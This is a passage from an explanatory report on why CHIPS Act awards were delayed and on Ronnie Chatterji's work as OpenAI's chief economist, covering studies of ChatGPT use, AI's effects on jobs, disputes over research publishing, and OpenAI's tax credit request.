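Companies and officials also argued over national security conditions, including those on cybersecurity, the protection of sensitive operations and the use of Chinese equipment. Fisher said some of these talks took a lot of time. Critics who thought the programme had too many goals had little reason to object to these conditions, since they wanted it to concentrate on security.

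These officials are judging their own work and have an interest in showing that the conditions they wrote did no harm. Schmidt's figure of 30 minutes also excludes the hours that companies spent preparing plans and his staff spent reading them. Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, an economist who commented on the study by Erten and colleagues, thought that requirements for childcare and diverse recruitment "likely contributed" to the delays, but he offered no measurement. Still, the officials admit to trouble with other rules, which makes their account of childcare easier to believe.

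### Back-dated wage checks

The Davis-Bacon Act of 1931 requires contractors on federally funded public works to pay construction workers the local prevailing wage. Congress applied it to CHIPS projects, and Schmidt said the industry accepted that. Problems arose over work that companies had done before they received an award.

Commerce wanted companies to start building early, and it was offering money for fabs already under construction as leverage to get more built. But once a company accepted federal money for such a fab, the wage rule covered work already done there, so what every contractor had paid had to be checked. On a large site, that could mean thousands of subcontractors and perhaps 20,000 workers who had since left. Federal officials had never dealt with such a case under the act, according to Fisher, and the Labor Department, which administers it, had to help resolve the problem.

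Fisher admitted that his office had not anticipated the problem and was "behind the ball". He and Schmidt do not say how many weeks it delayed any award. Still, of all the conditions, this one most clearly slowed the talks, and the burden came mainly from proving what workers had earned in the past.

### Environmental review

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions before making them. A CHIPS award could count as such a decision, even if the company was already building with its own money. Opponents could then sue, and a judge might order a longer study. Raimondo warned senators in 2023 that full reviews could delay projects by "up to years", according to American Compass.

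The CHIPS Program Office hired environmental specialists, asked companies for information early and published assessments of some projects. A bill to exempt CHIPS projects from the NEPA requirement passed the Senate twice but stalled in the House. American Compass thought Republican leaders there were holding out for a wider reform of permits. Congress passed the exemption, the Building Chips in America Act, in autumn 2024. It removed the NEPA requirement for certain kinds of project and ended a separate review of historic sites.

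The exemption came after all four of the largest companies had signed preliminary terms and shortly before their final awards. It therefore did little to speed up the earlier stages, but it reduced the risk that a lawsuit would delay the final awards. Fisher said NEPA had taken up time but was not that critical in the end, because Congress had stepped in.

The law covers Commerce's decision to provide money, but not permits from other federal agencies. Micron's plan for Clay, New York, still needed a federal review because it involved filling more than 200 acres of wetlands. Micron would have needed permission to do this even without a subsidy. According to the Congressional Research Service, the company reportedly pushed back its timetable after federal officials commented on its plans to limit the damage.

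### Why companies postponed their fabs

Some companies said they were waiting for government funding. TSMC announced its second Arizona fab in December 2022, with production due to start in 2026. In January 2024 it postponed the start by at least a year and gave uncertainty about its CHIPS award as one reason. Samsung had put off full production in Taylor, Texas, a month earlier. The trade press reported that Samsung had urged the government to pay faster, and suggested that slow funding was partly to blame for the delay.

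Both announcements came while the companies were bargaining with Commerce over their awards. That gave them a reason to blame late subsidies, since doing so would put pressure on Commerce. But the complaint was also plausible, because neither company had even preliminary terms yet. In January 2022, long before Commerce had written any conditions, local media reported that GlobalFoundries was also holding back construction plans for a fab in New York until Congress passed the CHIPS Act.

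Other postponements had little to do with the awards. In July 2023 TSMC delayed its first Arizona fab from 2024 to 2025 because it could not find enough workers skilled in installing chip-making equipment. It planned to bring workers from Taiwan, which Arizona's building unions opposed. That December the two sides agreed that TSMC would support a training programme, and the unions accepted that some specialists might come from abroad. The episode gives some support to Raimondo's argument for workforce plans, though a plan alone would not have produced trained installers in time.

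Intel delayed its Ohio fab to 2030, citing business needs and market demand. It had also complained of slow CHIPS funding in early 2024, but this later, longer delay came after it had a final award. Demand could also speed up construction. When orders for AI chips rose, TSMC brought forward production at the second fab it had postponed while waiting for money.

Local factors also contributed to delays. The county government in Clay blamed Micron's later delay on shortages of labour and supplies. In Peoria, Arizona, the chip-packaging company Amkor moved its planned factory to another site and put off production from 2027 to 2028. Residents had feared that the local water-recycling system could not remove industrial chemicals, but the city attributed the changes to market demand and a larger project.

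### Hiring before the law passed

Companies that had counted on federal money were more exposed when it came late. In the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper that the Congressional Research Service cites, Erten and colleagues tried to measure how early these companies began acting on the expectation of funding.

They used employment records for each county from 2015 to early 2025 and made two comparisons. One was between 149 counties with chip facilities and 752 counties with other high-tech employers, a number given in NBER's *Job Growth in Counties Targeted by the CHIPS and Science Act* (2026). The other was between 83 counties with fabs and 66 that had chip facilities but no fab. In each case they measured the change in chip jobs after June 2021, when the Senate passed an earlier version of the law, and subtracted the change in the comparison counties:

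*estimated effect = change in chip counties − change in comparison counties*

The first comparison gave an increase of 110 chip jobs per county, or 12.7%, and the second gave 180 jobs, or 11.8%. Multiplying by the number of affected counties gives about 16,400 and 14,900 jobs nationally. The researchers also estimated 15,000 to 30,000 jobs in construction and other related industries. They found no clear effect on the counties' total output.

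Most of the increase in chip jobs had happened by the time Biden signed the CHIPS Act in August 2022. Shares in American chipmakers had also jumped on 19 May 2021, the day after the earlier bill reached the Senate. The researchers took this as further evidence that the industry expected subsidies.

Chodorow-Reich was not convinced that the law caused all of this growth. The comparison counties had almost no chip workers, so the number subtracted was always close to zero and the method could not show whether chip employment would have risen anyway. When he instead compared the chip industry with other high-tech industries across the country, he still found that it grew unusually fast. But there was a worldwide chip shortage at the time, and employment in Germany's electronics industry followed a similar path once he adjusted for changes in how officials classified factories.

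Erten and colleagues replied that the shortage had become acute months before hiring took off, and that Canada saw no comparable rise. Both explanations may be partly right, since the shortage gave companies a reason to expand and the promise of subsidies encouraged them to do it in the United States. But Pinelopi Goldberg, another economist who commented on the study, noted that the job gains had almost disappeared by February 2025, after large layoffs at Intel.

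The study cannot show whether the conditions delayed the programme, because most of the hiring came before Commerce published any. It suggests that the promise of money could change companies' behaviour well before the first payment, so a late award did not necessarily delay investment by as much.

### Where Intel's 27 months went

Intel received the largest award, and the dates of each stage give a rough idea of what held it up.

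| Stage | Approximate length | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Law to funding notice | 6½ months | Hiring staff, writing the notice and three months of interagency review |
| Notice to Intel's last application | 6 to 7 months | Intel preparing its applications |
| Application to first offer | 2 to 3 months | Commerce evaluating the projects |
| First offer to preliminary terms | 4 months | Bargaining over money and milestones |
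| Preliminary terms to final award | 8 months | Due diligence and contract talks |

The last two stages took about twelve months, and the main obstacles were commercial terms and contract risk. Wage checks and security conditions probably accounted for some of that time at companies where they applied, but nobody has published a breakdown. Intel's poor results in August 2024 further complicated its talks.

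Conditions such as childcare are more likely to have caused delays in the second stage, when companies were writing their plans. Even then, Commerce could not control how fast a company applied, and Intel also had to prepare financial and technical details for several sites. In the first stage, accepting conditions that other departments wanted may have saved time by shortening the review.

Some of the remaining delay arose because Commerce was starting from scratch. Fisher estimated that a private-equity firm with lawyers and standard terms already in place might complete five or six large deals a year. Commerce announced nineteen awards in the four months to January 2025, after spending most of 2024 working out a contract that companies would sign. Settling the standard contract before companies applied might have saved months, whereas dropping the childcare plan would probably have saved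 Intel very little time.

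## What has Chatterji done as OpenAI's chief economist?

Chatterji returned to Duke for a little over a year after he left the White House. On 22 October 2024, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, appointed him as its first chief economist. OpenAI (2024) said he would study how AI affects growth and jobs, including the worldwide economic effects of building AI infrastructure and ways to help workers use the technology. The company hoped governments and academics would use the research, but also expected it to help OpenAI serve developers and business customers.

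He remains a professor at Duke, according to Stanford Data Science's *Aaron "Ronnie" Chatterji*. He still had the OpenAI job in August 2026, when OpenAI's *AI and the Next Development Leap* (2026) advertised a public conversation with its chief economist. A German news item that month, *OpenAI-Chefökonom sucht Mitarbeiter für einen Job, der sich ständig verändert* (2026), reported that he was looking to hire people who were comfortable with being uncomfortable.

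### What people do with ChatGPT

The main study Chatterji has co-written at OpenAI is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). It covers consumer users and estimated that about 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025. Most of the authors worked at OpenAI, and one, David Deming, is an economist at Harvard.

They used 1.58 million messages, drawn at random from more than 1.1 million conversations between May 2024 and July 2025, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI. OpenAI's own summary, *How people are using ChatGPT*, gives the sample as 1.5 million conversations, though this probably refers to messages.

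The researchers did not read any of the messages. After software had removed personal information, AI models sorted them by topic, by whether they were for work and by what the user wanted. "Asking", or seeking information or advice, accounted for 49% of messages. "Doing", or getting ChatGPT to produce something or carry out a task, made up 40%. The other 11% were "expressing", such as personal reflection and play. UNU's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* explains that the team also used a secure system that ran only approved queries and gave results only for groups of at least 100 users.

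The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to more than 70%, although work use also grew. Writing was the most common use at work, making up 40% of work messages in June 2025. In about two-thirds of all writing requests, users asked ChatGPT to change text they had supplied. National Review quoted the passage reporting that only 4.2% of all messages were about programming.

That last figure is a poor measure of how much programmers use AI, because the study left out business accounts and programmers often work with AI outside the ChatGPT app. The study also left out people under 18 and anyone who had not logged in, and the AI models could misclassify messages, especially those that mixed languages. The researchers inferred users' gender from their first names and estimated that women's share of users rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025.

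Chatterji and his co-authors concluded that ChatGPT creates economic value by helping people make decisions. The data show that people ask it for advice and often rate the answers well. The researchers would have needed to compare users with similar people who did not use ChatGPT to find out whether it improved users' decisions.

Chatterji's team at OpenAI now publishes regular updates. The latest, *Signals individual data*, came out on 26 October 2026 and covers messages up to September. The *2026Q1 update* found that the balance between work and other uses followed earlier trends. In August 2026, *From asking to doing* reported more than a billion users and found that people over 35 were sending a growing share of messages in almost every country.

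The August update's main statistic is that people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for "doing" at work as they are outside it. Outside work, asking is still the largest category. The statistic compares two settings, so it does not show that people have moved from asking questions to handing over tasks, although the update's title suggests this.

Another study from the team, in July 2026, looked at what people with different jobs use ChatGPT for. OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* reports that the researchers classified more than 800,000 messages from American users. They used the department and role that business customers gave when signing up. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* reports that 61.5% of the work messages were about generic tasks such as writing emails, 21.8% were about tasks from the user's own occupation and 16.8% were about tasks from someone else's.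 Of the non-generic messages, 43.5% were about another occupation's work. For example, a salesperson might explore customer data that would once have gone to an analyst. The study does not show how well the salesperson does it, or whether the company then needs fewer analysts.

### Does exposure mean replacement?

Economists call a job "exposed" to AI if AI could do many of its tasks. According to 杨, in *AI会带来失业？*, Chatterji argued at the European Central Bank's annual forum in Sintra, Portugal, in mid-2026 that a task's exposure does not mean AI will replace the person doing it. He said that software jobs had not declined as many people expected. He also told the central bankers about his father, an economist who ran his regressions on a mainframe with punch cards until he brought a personal computer into the office in 1985. The computer made his father more productive, but the story does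 not address how it affected anyone whose job was to punch the cards.

Richmond (2026) makes the argument in more detail in *The AI jobs transition framework*, an April 2026 report from Chatterji's team. The report sorts more than 900 occupations into four groups, and Chatterji wrote the foreword.

| Group | Share of US jobs | Why jobs fall into it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High automation risk | 18% | AI can do much of the work, and there is little need for a person | Bookkeepers |
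| Will reorganise | 24% | A person is still needed, but demand won't grow enough to keep everyone employed | Human resources specialists |
| Grow with AI | 12% | Lower costs may create enough extra demand to support more jobs | Software developers |
| Less immediate change | 46% | No clear effect in the near term | Home health aides |

The outcome for the third group depends on how much more people buy when a price falls, or the elasticity of demand. Suppose AI reduces both the labour needed for a service and its price by 10%. If the elasticity is 0.8, customers buy 8% more, and the total labour needed is 0.90 × 1.08, or about 97% of the original amount. If the elasticity is 1.5, it is 0.90 × 1.15, or 103.5%. In this example, employment rises only if the elasticity is above about 1.1.

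Richmond estimated these elasticities by asking GPT-5.4, one of OpenAI's own models, rather than by measuring them from sales or wages. She also asked the model to judge how much each job needs a person. She calls the elasticities rough indicators and says they largely agree with published research, but for teachers the model's estimate was 0.3 to 0.45, while a study in Wisconsin found 0.72.

The results also allow a less reassuring interpretation than Chatterji's. The first two groups, where employment may fall, contain 42% of jobs, while the group where it may grow contains 12%. Richmond says the groups are not forecasts of job losses, but she warns that AI could eventually make some work so cheap that extra demand no longer protects employment.

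In Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026), Chatterji used programming to explain why demand might grow. He said people had assumed that the world needed a fixed amount of code, but "now I'm writing code, you're writing code". Since he is an economist and was speaking to a journalist, his example shows that there can be much more code without any more programmers. The July study similarly found people using AI for work that belongs to other occupations.

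The evidence so far mostly supports his view of the present. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a paper by Federal Reserve staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), found that effects on the labour market "so far appear small and somewhat mixed". Axios reported that unemployment had risen less in the jobs with the highest automation risk than in those facing less immediate change. But Morningstar's *Even OpenAI's top economist thinks the AI job apocalypse is overstated* cited large layoffs linked to AI at Oracle, Snap and Block, and a harder market for new graduates. Companies may have other reasons for layoffs that they blame on AI, but a weak market for graduates could be an early sign of trouble that doesn't show in national figures. The Federal Reserve economists did most of their analysis by June 2026, so it reveals little about the effects of newer models.

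### Are workers using it wrongly?

AI could in theory handle about 90% of the tasks in the jobs at highest risk, but OpenAI's data suggest that people use it for less than a quarter of that. At a conference in February 2026, Chatterji attributed this to employees choosing tasks that are either too small, such as using a chatbot like a search engine, or too big, such as solving a billion-dollar problem. He called closing the gap between what models can do and how people use them "the biggest story in AI in 2026", according to Semafor's *AI’s challenge is not the tech, but the user* (2026).

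This explanation is convenient for a company that sells the tool, though it may be true of some workers. Carollo and colleagues found that most firms used AI lightly or not at all, which is a different problem from using it badly. In his foreword, Chatterji gives a broader explanation, that businesses and institutions take time to adjust.

OpenAI's measure of the gap also has a weakness. OpenAI does not know the occupations of the consumers in this data, so it matches their messages to tasks and the tasks to jobs. Richmond reports that use is about three times higher in the riskiest jobs, but this means use for the kinds of task those jobs involve. A student's request for help with a spreadsheet could count as bookkeeping.

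### Research or advocacy?

Chatterji's team uses data controlled by OpenAI to study a product the company sells. Other researchers can download the totals, but they have to trust OpenAI's classifications because they cannot check them against the original messages. OpenAI has a good privacy reason for withholding those messages.

In December 2025 WIRED reported that Tom Cunningham, a member of the team and the second-named author of the ChatGPT study, had left OpenAI in September after growing frustrated with limits on what he could publish. His farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025). WIRED's sources said that at least one other member of the team had also left, and that the company had become more cautious about publishing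 on harms such as job losses. Cunningham now works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, according to its page *Tom Cunningham*.

OpenAI denied suppressing research. Its spokesman, Rob Friedlander, said the company had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji, and that the team's work covered disruption as well as benefits. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, wrote to staff that OpenAI should discuss hard subjects, but that because it also puts AI into the world, "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes".

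Kwon has a point, since a company that finds its product is putting people out of work ought to do something about it. But if researchers have to wait until the company has a remedy, the public may learn of the problem late.

Neither eWeek nor Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* identifies a particular study that OpenAI held back. The April 2026 report, which found that employment may fall in 42% of jobs, also shows that the team can publish unwelcome numbers, at least since the dispute became public. The stronger reason for concern is that Chatterji reports to Chris Lehane, according to Gizmodo, which cites WIRED. Lehane is the chief global affairs officer, and his job includes making OpenAI's case to governments. Working under him could influence what the economists publish even if he never edits their research.

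Complaints about publishing at OpenAI predate Chatterji's time there. Miles Brundage, its head of policy research, left the month Chatterji arrived and wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that he wanted "more freedom to publish". Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI disbanded his team and reassigned its economic researchers. Brundage still thought the company was an exciting place for many kinds of work.

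### OpenAI's request for the chip tax credit

On 27 October 2025 Lehane (2025) wrote to Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office. OpenAI asked the government to extend the 35% investment tax credit for chip factories to the chip supply chain, AI servers, AI data centres and electrical equipment such as transformers. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025) reported the request on 7 November. A letter that the Senate Banking Committee published later that month described the request as an attempt to repurpose a credit that Congress had created to bring chip supply chains back to the United States.

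OpenAI made the request, and there is no good reason to attribute it to Chatterji. Lehane used an economic argument close to Chatterji's field, an internal estimate that the first $1 trillion spent on AI infrastructure could add more than 5% to GDP growth over three years. In Me, Myself, and AI's *Science, Innovation, and Economic Growth* (2025), Chatterji also talked about a near-term boost from chips and data centres, but that is not an endorsement of the tax credit.

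At 35%, every $100 billion of qualifying investment would cost the government $35 billion, almost as much as the whole CHIPS factory budget. In his letter, Lehane put planned investment in Stargate, OpenAI's data centre project, at more than $400 billion over three years, though not all of it would necessarily qualify.

Chatterji's test for CHIPS awards was whether a project would go ahead without the subsidy. OpenAI's case for subsidising its own data centres is weak by that test, because Lehane wrote in the same letter that Stargate was ahead of schedule. The case for subsidising transformer production is stronger, because Lehane reported waits of more than two years for critical equipment, and a tax credit might persuade a manufacturer to build a factory it would otherwise put off.
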